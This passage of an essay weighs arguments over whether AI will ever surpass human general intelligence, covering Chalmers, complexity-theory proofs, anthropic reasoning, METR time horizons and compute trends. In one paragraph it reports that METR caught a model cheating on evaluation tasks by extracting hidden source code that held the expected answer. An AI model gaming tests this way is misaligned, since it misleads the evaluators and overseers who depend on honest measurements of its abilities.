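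In a related argument from the theory of computation, the AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord holds that people belong to a more powerful class of system than ordinary computers, and that an ordinary computer can never create a member of that class. In his reply to critics, Chalmers says that if people do belong to it, nature must contain processes that ordinary computers lack, and an artificial system could use those processes too. If people are instead in the same class as ordinary computers, that class includes both mice and Einstein, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that Einstein is near the top.

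A more practical objection is complexity. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the human brain and body, and that no mathematics can model such systems well enough for a computer to reproduce what they do. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky had earlier suggested that the brain may be too complex to emulate soon. Chalmers answered him by allowing more time, with a century to simulate cells and their connections, another for the remaining structure of neurons and the brain as a whole, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admits that these are rough guesses.

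If Landgrebe and Smith are right, more time would not help, because the necessary mathematics is missing in principle. But they set the standard too high. A weather simulation diverges from the real weather within a couple of weeks but still produces realistic weather. An emulated accountant who diverged from the original in the same way would still be an accountant. They also assume that builders need a model of intelligence, but people train neural networks without writing equations for conversation or tax law. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that human life keeps changing, so past examples won't prepare a machine for the future. That is a good reason to expect machines to make mistakes in unfamiliar situations, but people also make mistakes in such situations.

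Two thought experiments cast doubt on whether an emulation would be intelligent. John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions fluently by following a rulebook. Because the man still understands no Chinese, Searle concluded that running the right program is not enough for understanding. Ned Block described a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up stored replies, without doing anything that anyone would call thinking. In both examples, the answers are good and the doubt is only about what happens inside the system, so a person can accept both and still expect machines to outdo people at most tasks.

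Some critics of Chalmers feared that AI would leave out understanding, embodiment or culture. Lacking a body or culture could well hurt an AI's performance, for instance in nursing or negotiation. Chalmers replies that builders can supply both, either with a robot body and the company of other intelligent systems or with a simulated environment, which takes more computing. The engineer Igor Aleksander held that nobody could design such a machine without complete knowledge of the human mind. Chalmers replies that builders could copy the brain first and understand it later.

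This case has a gap because it relies on a forecast about technology, that people will manage to record a brain's structure in enough detail to run it. A 2008 report by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that emulation might be possible within decades, but Chalmers is a little sceptical of that. Copying a brain would also improve on it only by running it faster or in large numbers, so the step beyond the human level needs other arguments.

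### A theorem about learning from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that thinking is a form of computation and that a machine could in principle do it. But they claim to have proved that nobody can feasibly produce a machine with human-level intelligence by training it on human behaviour.

Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has it much easier than any real one. She can sample from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of situations paired with what people do in them. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Within a fixed limit on program length, she has to find an algorithm for which

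$$p - \frac{h}{b} \ge \epsilon(n).$$

In this formula, $p$ is the probability that the algorithm reacts to a randomly drawn situation as a person might. A person might show $h$ of the $b$ possible behaviours, so the fraction is the chance of picking a human-like one at random. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$, where $n$ is the greatest length of a situation's description. So her algorithm only has to beat guessing by a little, and she only has to succeed some of the time.

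The proof links her task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers, and must work out whether some short, efficient program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver is promised that one of these is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable, which means that, on standard assumptions, the time needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that large cases can't be solved in practice.

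Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could run it several times on the examples, test each resulting program on fresh ones, and keep the best. If the best program beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if it didn't, almost certainly none does. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so Ingenia can't have a fast learning method. van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that differs from people in exponentially many situations, however convincing it looks in casual tests.

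*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that the proof requires a method that works on every distribution $\mathcal{D}$ that a computer can sample efficiently. But Ingenia only needs a method that works on human behaviour, which is one highly structured distribution. Chess players, for example, make legal moves. Computer scientists have long known that some simple functions can't feasibly be learned. The proof shows that every fast learning method fails on some distribution, but not that human behaviour is one of those distributions.

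Guerzhoy tests this by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. The same steps would then show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, but a neural network learned to do so in 2012. The steps would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. The network succeeded because its design suited natural images, and a design suited to human behaviour may exist too.

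Guerzhoy also considers a possible repair to the argument, which is that people can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, so perhaps some human behaviour is as unpredictable as the output of a hash function. He replies that learning would be easier if the data included the written working, and that leaving it out would make the problem artificial. But he doesn't claim that learning human behaviour is feasible, and he accepts that people may never find a suitable design. The theorem should therefore hardly change anyone's credence in either direction.

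Even a sound version of the proof by van Rooij and colleagues would leave largely open whether AI can surpass people, because Ingenia, the proof's hypothetical engineer, is trying to match them. AlphaGo beat people at Go partly by playing moves that professionals would not have played. Van Rooij and colleagues extend their conclusion to whole capacities such as reasoning and language, but the extension relies on the same proof. Children learn their parents' language from limited samples within a few years. They presumably start with helpful biases, and nobody has shown that engineers can't give machines similar ones.

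### Evolution and the lucky planet

Chalmers's other argument for human-level AI is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. In 1976, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the situation to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it.

In one version of the argument, engineers would rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's animals have about $10^{25}$ neurons, and that simulating these over a billion years of evolution, in one year of computing, would take $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ operations a second. (The inputs they list seem to give at least $10^{34}$.) A century of progress at the pace they assume would raise the $10^{16}$ operations a second available in 2012 to only about $10^{31}$. Engineers could get by with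 much less computation, because much of natural selection acts on traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, but the reduction might be five orders of magnitude or twenty-five. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that this version of the argument succeeds.

The more general version of the argument is that if blind search could find intelligence, the problem can't be extremely hard. Shulman and Bostrom consider whether a selection effect undermines this. Suppose intelligence evolves on most planets with life, or on only one in $10^{1000}$. In both cases, everyone who asks how hard intelligence is to produce lives on a planet where it evolved. We would observe the same thing either way, so on this reasoning our existence is not evidence of how hard intelligence is to produce.

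Whether the reasoning is right depends on an unsettled dispute about how to treat one's own existence as evidence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You wake up, see that your room number is between 1 and 10, and have to judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

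Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from all the people who exist. Such a pick is certain to be in the first ten rooms on heads and has a 1% chance of it on tails, so

$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.01} = \frac{100}{101}.$$

Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for possibilities with more people in them. Tails is therefore a hundred times more likely than heads before you look at the number. Seeing the number cancels this advantage, so you end at even odds.

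Applied to evolution, the self-indication assumption favours, by a factor of about $10^{1000}$, the view that intelligence evolves easily, because many more observers like us would then exist. This would rescue the evolutionary argument, but the same logic requires anyone who gives the slightest chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us to become certain of it. It also leads to a conclusion about evolution that no biological evidence could realistically overturn, which is not very reassuring.

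If we assume only self-sampling, the evidence has to come from events that our existence didn't require. The octopus is the best example. Its last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses have since independently evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence separately. Since we could have existed without any of this, these cases suggest that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to a fairly intelligent animal without much luck.

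In a set of slides, Shulman gives three readings of this evidence. Human-level intelligence may evolve easily. A rare step may separate crows, octopuses and chimpanzees from us. Or our common ancestor with these animals may have had an unusually good design for a nervous system, which all its descendants inherited. The evidence doesn't rule out the second reading, because no other species has reached our level, or the third, because nervous systems of that kind evolved only once. The lack of other species at our level is still only weak evidence of a rare step, because the first species to get there tends to take over the niche.

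Timing gives another clue. Call a step "hard" if it would normally take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. On the few planets where $n$ such steps all happen in time, they fall at random points in that period. If it lasts $T$ years, the chance that the last step has happened by year $t$ is

$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{n}.$$

Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce us and may have had 1.1 billion habitable years left. If evolving intelligence like ours took three hard (very unlikely) steps, about half of the planets where it evolved would have produced it as early as Earth did. With seven hard steps, the economist Robin Hanson calculated, the share is about a fifth, and with twenty it is about 1%. Hundreds of hard steps are therefore very unlikely, and probably no more than one has happened in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those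 of chimpanzees.

However, this limits how many lucky steps there were, but not how lucky each one was. Hanson compares evolution to somebody who has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and whom we only hear about if they succeed. A lock that would normally take a million years to pick would still seem to have opened in about a quarter of an hour. The physicist Brandon Carter, who devised this kind of model, took our late arrival as evidence that intelligence is rare, because if it usually evolved quickly, it would probably have appeared on Earth much earlier.

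How much this luck matters for AI depends on which steps in evolution required it. Luck in the origin of life or of complex cells is irrelevant to engineers, because computers do not need living cells. But if the first nervous system or the step from chimpanzees to people was the rare event, building AI could be harder than evolution's success suggests. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but does not defeat it.

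Chalmers largely agrees, and treats the evolutionary argument as secondary to emulation. The selection effect does not weaken the argument from the brain, because even if the brain evolved through a one-in-$10^{1000}$ accident, people can study the result without repeating the accident.

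## What past progress supports

The brain is evidence that machines can match people. It is no evidence that anyone is on the way to building such a machine. For that, forecasters turn to the record of AI progress, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

- AI's measured ability has risen steadily for years.
- The causes of the rise will continue.
- Human-level performance lies further along the same curve.
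- AI will therefore reach human level and pass it.

A person can accept the first claim and doubt the others. Hubert Dreyfus credited his brother Stuart with the remark that calling early AI a step towards human intelligence was like saying that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards the moon. The monkey does get measurably higher, but it can't climb past the top of the tree.

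### Measuring ability in hours

Most AI tests are poorly suited to tracking long-term progress, because models go from failing a test to nearly perfect scores within a few years, and a score of 60% on one test means something quite different from 60% on another.

METR's time horizons avoid this problem because they measure every task on the same scale, the time it takes people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, the longest of which take about 16 hours. They then gave the same tasks to AI agents, which are models with tools that let them run code and work in many steps. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people had about five years' experience on average, and the length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the times from their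 successful attempts.

For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of task length, a procedure set out in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress.) One way to write the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the time the task takes a person and $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve passes 0.8, which is $h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$.

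| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | About 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the METR paper's authors. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured, so the last two rows are not strictly comparable with the others. METR (2026) reports that the new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error.

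A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, can be trusted only with much shorter tasks. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes. If its 50% horizon was exactly 16 hours, $\beta$ is about 0.84, and the same curve gives a 99% horizon of around four minutes. METR publishes no 99% figures, because they would require many more tasks and a few broken ones would distort the result. Success also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

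The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Later estimates for recent models are closer to four months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, tested how much these numbers depend on treating the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable. An error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only about 1.2 doublings, or five months of progress at the recent pace.

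In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a time horizon of a few minutes in 2023, so some of the rapid growth over the next two years came from crossing this easy range. Above 30 minutes, the relation between length and difficulty is close to a straight line up to the longest tasks tested, but nobody knows whether that holds for tasks that take months.

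### Beyond sixteen hours

In January METR raised the number of tasks longer than eight hours from 14 to 31. By February the enlarged set was almost too easy as well, according to METR (2026). When a model succeeds at nearly everything, the estimate of the task length at which it succeeds half the time depends on a few very long tasks, and METR had to estimate how long many of those take humans. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now marks estimates above 16 hours as unreliable.

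Cheating has made the measurement even harder. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and caught it cheating more often than any other public model tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

On 20 November, METR published new measurements that used longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff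 judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

### An index and a mathematics test

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't rely on human times. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests by assuming that model $m$'s score on test $b$ follows

$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the test's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. The fit finds the values that best explain all the scores together. Models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link them, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met.

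GPT-4 scored about 126 on this scale in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 166, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The pace rose from about 10 points a year between the first two models to about 15 between the last two. Epoch estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI, using an internal version of the index, estimates 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

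In the models METR has measured, a gain of about five ECI points corresponds to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 to 16.4 points a year, the horizon would double every 3.7 to 4.3 months, which fits METR's figures. This agreement is limited support for the trend because the five-point estimate comes from the same models. The index's rise is good evidence that models are improving across many tests, but the index has no human reference point, so estimating how far models still have to go requires a separate comparison with people. Doubters will also question whether a single number can represent intelligence at all.

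FrontierMath's top level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems written by professional mathematicians. When it came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 and then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. These errors may explain some early failures, but they can't explain most of the rise in scores.

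### What has driven the scores up

If nobody knew why AI had improved, the trend would be a weak guide to the future. Two of the causes can be measured. Epoch estimates that the computation used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. It also estimates that the computation needed to reach a given accuracy at predicting text has halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. Halving every eight months is a gain of about 2.8 times a year, so the "effective" computation grows about

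$$4.3 \times 2.8 \approx 12$$

times a year. The two causes aren't independent, because researchers discover better methods partly by running experiments on more chips. If spending on chips stalled, the growth in efficiency would probably slow too.

Figures that OpenAI released in November 2026 suggest that AI progress has come from different methods at different times. They measure how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this measure barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period of almost three years. The models still became far more useful in that time, mainly because OpenAI trained them to reason through problems before answering. From GPT-5.3 onwards, pretraining improved quickly again. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that this pattern is an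 artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested on only a small amount of text.

In the "biological anchors" model, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation human-level AI would need, based on how much nature used to produce human intelligence, and asked when people could afford that much. Epoch AI's review of forecasting models gives her range as $10^{24}$ operations, for a brain's lifetime of learning, to $10^{52}$, for the whole of evolution. The low end has already proved too low, since Epoch puts GPT-4's training at about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations and GPT-4 was plainly not human-level. The high end is far out of reach. The model's estimate of a 78% chance of transformative AI by 2100 depends on how probability is spread between these extremes, and across 28 orders of magnitude it could be spread in many other ways.

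### From two days' work to a year's

A full-time worker puts in about 2,000 hours a year. To get from 16 hours to 2,000, the horizon has to grow 125-fold, and

$$\log_2 125 \approx 7,$$

so it needs seven more doublings. At four months each they take 28 months, and at seven months each they take 49. Counting from spring 2026, AI would complete half of such year-long tasks by the second half of 2028 or by 2030.

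The difference between those dates matters greatly to a government or to somebody choosing a career, but it hardly affects whether this will ever happen. If each of the seven doublings took five years, fifteen times as long as recently, they would take 35 years in total. At ten years each, they would still be finished before 2100.

A ceiling is another matter. Suppose the horizon can never exceed 200 hours, and that it follows the usual S-shaped curve towards that limit:

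$$h(t) = \frac{200}{1 + 11.5 \times 2^{-t/4}},$$

with $t$ in months and $h(0) = 16$. The table compares this with growth that doubles every four months for good.

| Time from now | Unlimited growth | Ceiling of 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months ago | 4 hours | 4.3 hours |
| Now | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| In 12 months | 128 hours | 82 hours |
| In 28 months | 2,048 hours | 184 hours |

Eight months ago the two curves differed by only about 6%, while METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 covers a twelvefold range, so no analysis of past horizons could show which curve progress will follow. METR gives much the same reason for not fitting an S-curve to its data. It has seen no slowdown, and on the early part of such a curve, tiny changes in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

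Every exponential trend in a finite world flattens eventually, so doubters are right to expect an S-curve. What they need is a reason to think that it flattens below human level. The absence of any slowdown so far rules out only a ceiling close to present performance. A crude way to put a number on the rest is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance that a run of successes continues when nothing else is known. After $n$ successes in a row, the chance of another $m$ without a failure is

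$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

The horizon has doubled about 14 times since 2019, from a few seconds to 16 hours. The rule gives a 15/22, or 68%, chance of seven more doublings. It treats the doublings as interchangeable, which Fithian's results show they aren't, and it ignores everything known about chips and algorithms. Still, 68% seems a fair indication of how much the trend alone can support. That figure covers only the present run of progress, and people can start again after a stall.

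### Chips, power, data and money

The best-known reason to expect a slowdown is that the inputs can't keep growing at this rate. Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion and companies want to use four times as much computation each year. If chips give about 1.4 times more computation per dollar each year, spending has to grow by a factor of about 2.9 each year. A single run would then cost $1 trillion after six or seven years, and no company could pay for many more years of that growth.

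Ord expects an appreciable slowdown sooner, from 2027. He argues that companies used very little computation when they began training models to reason by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for right answers), so they could multiply that amount many times while hardly raising the total bill. Now that this training takes up a large share of the bill, another tenfold increase would make the total nearly ten times larger. He also considers the training inefficient, estimating in 2025 that a company needs about 10,000 times more of it to get the same improvement as from letting a model compute for 100 times longer before it answers.

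In 2024, Epoch studied whether electricity, chip production, training data and delays in moving information between chips would limit the size of training runs. It concluded that a run of about $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations, some 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used, would be feasible by 2030. Ord and Epoch could both be right, because a run that size could be feasible without its results justifying the cost.

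The evidence from inside the companies is thin. After about eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, METR reported seeing no sign of major obstacles in algorithms, computation or data over the next 12 months. But it had changed its mind about those obstacles several times during the assessment and wasn't confident in the conclusion, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

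Suppose Ord's slowdown is severe, and growth in effective computation falls from twelvefold a year to twofold. If the horizon depends on effective computation in the same way as before, each doubling takes

$$\frac{\ln 12}{\ln 2} \approx 3.6$$

times as long, and the seven doublings take a little over eight years instead of 28 months. Limits on money and power therefore do a lot of damage to forecasts of AGI by 2028 or 2030. They damage the case for "ever" only if progress almost stops, and if nobody finds a way to get more from the chips that already exist. People run on about 20 watts of brain power and learn from far less text than any language model, so physics leaves an enormous amount of efficiency to be found.

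Data may be a harder constraint to overcome. Companies have already used much of the good public text, and reinforcement learning can replace it only where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. That rules out choosing a research direction, because nobody knows for months or years whether the choice was good.

### Tests are easier than jobs

METR's tasks are deliberately tidy, with clear instructions, no need for knowledge of earlier conversations, and results that a program can score. METR likens its human completion times to those of a new hire or freelance contractor, since someone who knows a project well would finish much sooner. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original study, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* also criticises the tasks as unrealistic.

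OpenAI and Google have now published figures from their own researchers' work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates made by converting the ECI into hours are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Naam says the gap is widening, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend implies.

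That should worry anyone who relies on the trend. OpenAI's figures also allow a rough check. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for two ranges of task length. The last two rows of the table come from fitting METR's curve to those rates, with each range placed at its midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
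|---|---|---|
| Success on 2- to 4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4- to 8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these numbers, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, nearly as fast as on METR's tests. The 80% horizon grew much more slowly, at a rate that would double it in about 19 months. Two data points are weak evidence for a trend, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. But if the pattern is real, both Naam's view of reliability and the optimists' view of task length are right, because agents are learning to complete long tasks some of the time much faster than they are learning to complete short ones nearly all of the time.

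The slope of the curve also fell, from $\beta = 1$ to about 0.66, so task length now predicts failure less well. The kind of work probably matters more. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 72% at answering technical questions, but only 25% at writing the software that runs finished models for users.

Even a doubling time of 19 months is compatible with AI eventually surpassing human general intelligence on most tasks. Going from 16-minute tasks to 2,000-hour tasks, about a year of work, takes about 13 doublings. At that rate, AI would be able to complete 80% of year-long tasks after about twenty years. This assumes that the doubling continues, and the fear is that reliability on messy work will level off because developers can't train AI on tasks that nobody can score.

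Low scores on hard new tests are weaker evidence of such a limit than they seem. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) presents a test of valuable professional work, including law, finance and chip design, on which the best model scores 12%. Scores on Tier 4 of FrontierMath began at about 5%. Test designers look for tasks that current models fail, so scores on a new test nearly always start low, and the relevant evidence is whether they then rise. METR's judgment tasks are too new to show a trend. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told *MIT Technology Review* that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on those tasks, and that much more work is needed.

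A model may also score well because it saw the answers in training, a problem called contamination, in which case its score measures memory. FrontierMath is open to this suspicion because OpenAI funded it and had access to many of its problems. METR reduces the risk by keeping many of its tasks private. Contamination inflates particular scores, but it can't account for the trend as a whole. The best evidence for this is that AI has also solved open problems in mathematics, which had no answers to memorise. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, also rose steeply during 2026.

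### If language models are a dead end

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He thinks a system that learns mainly by predicting text never acquires a good model of the physical world, so it can't predict the results of its actions well enough to plan, and that more text won't fix this. He proposes training systems on video and other sensory data so that they learn to predict, at a more abstract level, what happens next in the world.

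LeCun might be right, and the weakness of robots compared with chatbots supports his view. His specific doubts about reasoning have held up less well, now that models trained to reason solve research problems in mathematics. If he is right, the time horizon measures progress along a route that doesn't lead to human-level intelligence, and the curve could flatten well short of it. But he has said repeatedly that machines will one day surpass people in every field, and he works on the methods he thinks will get them there. Someone who accepts his argument should put less weight on the trend and expect later dates, but the argument, like the AAAI survey's doubts about scaling, doesn't imply that machines will never surpass people.

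Past changes of method give mild support to the view that new methods will keep AI improving when current ones stall. Neural networks replaced hand-written rules, and training models to reason kept scores rising while pretraining did not advance. Overall progress may well be a series of S-curves, each rising as the one before it flattens. Another successful method isn't guaranteed, but more money and talent are going into the search than ever before, and a company whose models stopped improving would have a strong reason to search harder.

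### Seventy years of failed predictions

Doubters can point to earlier confident forecasts about AI. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, suggested that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as language and abstraction. Soon afterwards Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written an early theorem-proving program, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

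Other programmes also fell short. After a demonstration of machine translation in 1954, its backers said the problem could be solved in three to five years. In 1966 a committee advising the American government found so little progress that most of the funding ended. Japan's Fifth Generation project spent the 1980s trying to build computers that reasoned with logic and missed most of its aims.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Experts' predictions were similar to non-experts'. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the early forecasts in 2016 and found that some researchers really were overconfident from 1956 to 1973, but that later writers have exaggerated how widespread this was, since many researchers of the time gave no dates or expected a long wait.

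This is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a year. Simon's reasoning also resembled the trend argument. He had watched programs solve small problems and assumed that larger ones were more of the same. But the number of possibilities to search grew so fast with the size of the problem that methods that had worked on toy examples failed on larger ones. The present trend has a better foundation, because people have measured it over many doublings and on tasks of increasing length, but extending it to tasks that take months or years is again an extrapolation.

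How much should the failures count against "ever"? Imagine someone in 1956 who gives a 30% chance that machines will never surpass people, and who thinks that if they ever will, there is a chance $f$ that they do so within 70 years. It hasn't happened, so her probability of "never" should now be

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7\,(1 - f)}.$$

If $f$ was 20%, the probability of "never" is now 35%. If $f$ was 50%, it is 46%. "Never" becomes more likely than not only if $f$ was above 57%. Someone as confident as Simon, with $f$ at 95%, should now put it at 90%. The failed predictions therefore count heavily against the views of those who made them, but only slightly against the views of someone who had always expected a long wait. In hindsight, a long wait was the sensible expectation, because the fastest computers of 1965 did a few million operations a second and even the simplest simulation of a brain's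 neurons needs about $10^{14}$.

The economist Tom Davidson built a forecast almost entirely from this record. His "semi-informative priors" model treats each year of research, or each unit of effort, as a trial that has so far failed, and estimates the chance of success in later trials with a more cautious variant of Laplace's rule. Epoch AI gives its result as an 11% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and 20% by 2100, far below what surveys of researchers find. The model ignores how close AI has come, so it would give the same forecast in 2026 even if chatbots still produced nonsense. It is best used as a starting point, before considering any of the trends.

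Recent forecasters who did use the trends have missed in both directions. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought it plausible that horizons would reach eight hours by August 2025. They had reached only a little over two, and Greenblatt (2025) moved his expectations later in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon for the end of that year. By March, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) already thought her forecast was much too low, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Errors like these amount to a few doublings at most, which shifts predicted dates by months or a couple of years.

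Sceptics have also been wrong about AI. Machine translation and computer chess both succeeded, decades late, after many people had dismissed them. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that only a generally intelligent program would be able to beat every human at chess. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997.

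## Whether the argument needs intelligence to be one quantity

Deep Blue could beat the world chess champion but couldn't play draughts or read a newspaper. This contradicted Hofstadter's guess, but it also gives doubters an argument. If skill at chess didn't predict skill at conversation, rising scores in mathematics and programming may not predict skill at research, nursing or cooking. There may not even be a general intelligence for machines to surpass.

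### No ladder of minds

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made the best-known version of the objection that intelligence is not one quantity in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium in 2017. He asks how anyone would rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is less capable in other ways. Kelly argues that because animals can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, machines can't surpass us on one, and the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

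Kelly also argues that every engineering design involves trade-offs, so a machine that does everything will, like a Swiss army knife, do each thing worse than a specialized tool. He therefore expects machines to beat us at many kinds of thinking, but doubts that any single machine will ever beat us at all of them.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel give a more careful version in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and consider it more general when it works across a wider range of goals and environments. There are a huge number of both, and nobody has a non-arbitrary way to list and weigh them, so equally reasonable scoring methods might give the same system very different scores. They also consider the human standard too narrow, since we can't sense electric fields in water or calculate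 a hundred digits of pi in our heads. They expect AI to remain "strange", far better than us at some things and worse at others, sometimes within a single field.

The objection that intelligence isn't one quantity combines a point about meaning with a point about evidence. If "surpass human general intelligence" has no meaning, nobody should give it either a low probability or one above one half, so this point doesn't support "never". The point about evidence is a bigger problem for the forecasters. If abilities are separate, recent trends are evidence only about the abilities that people have measured.

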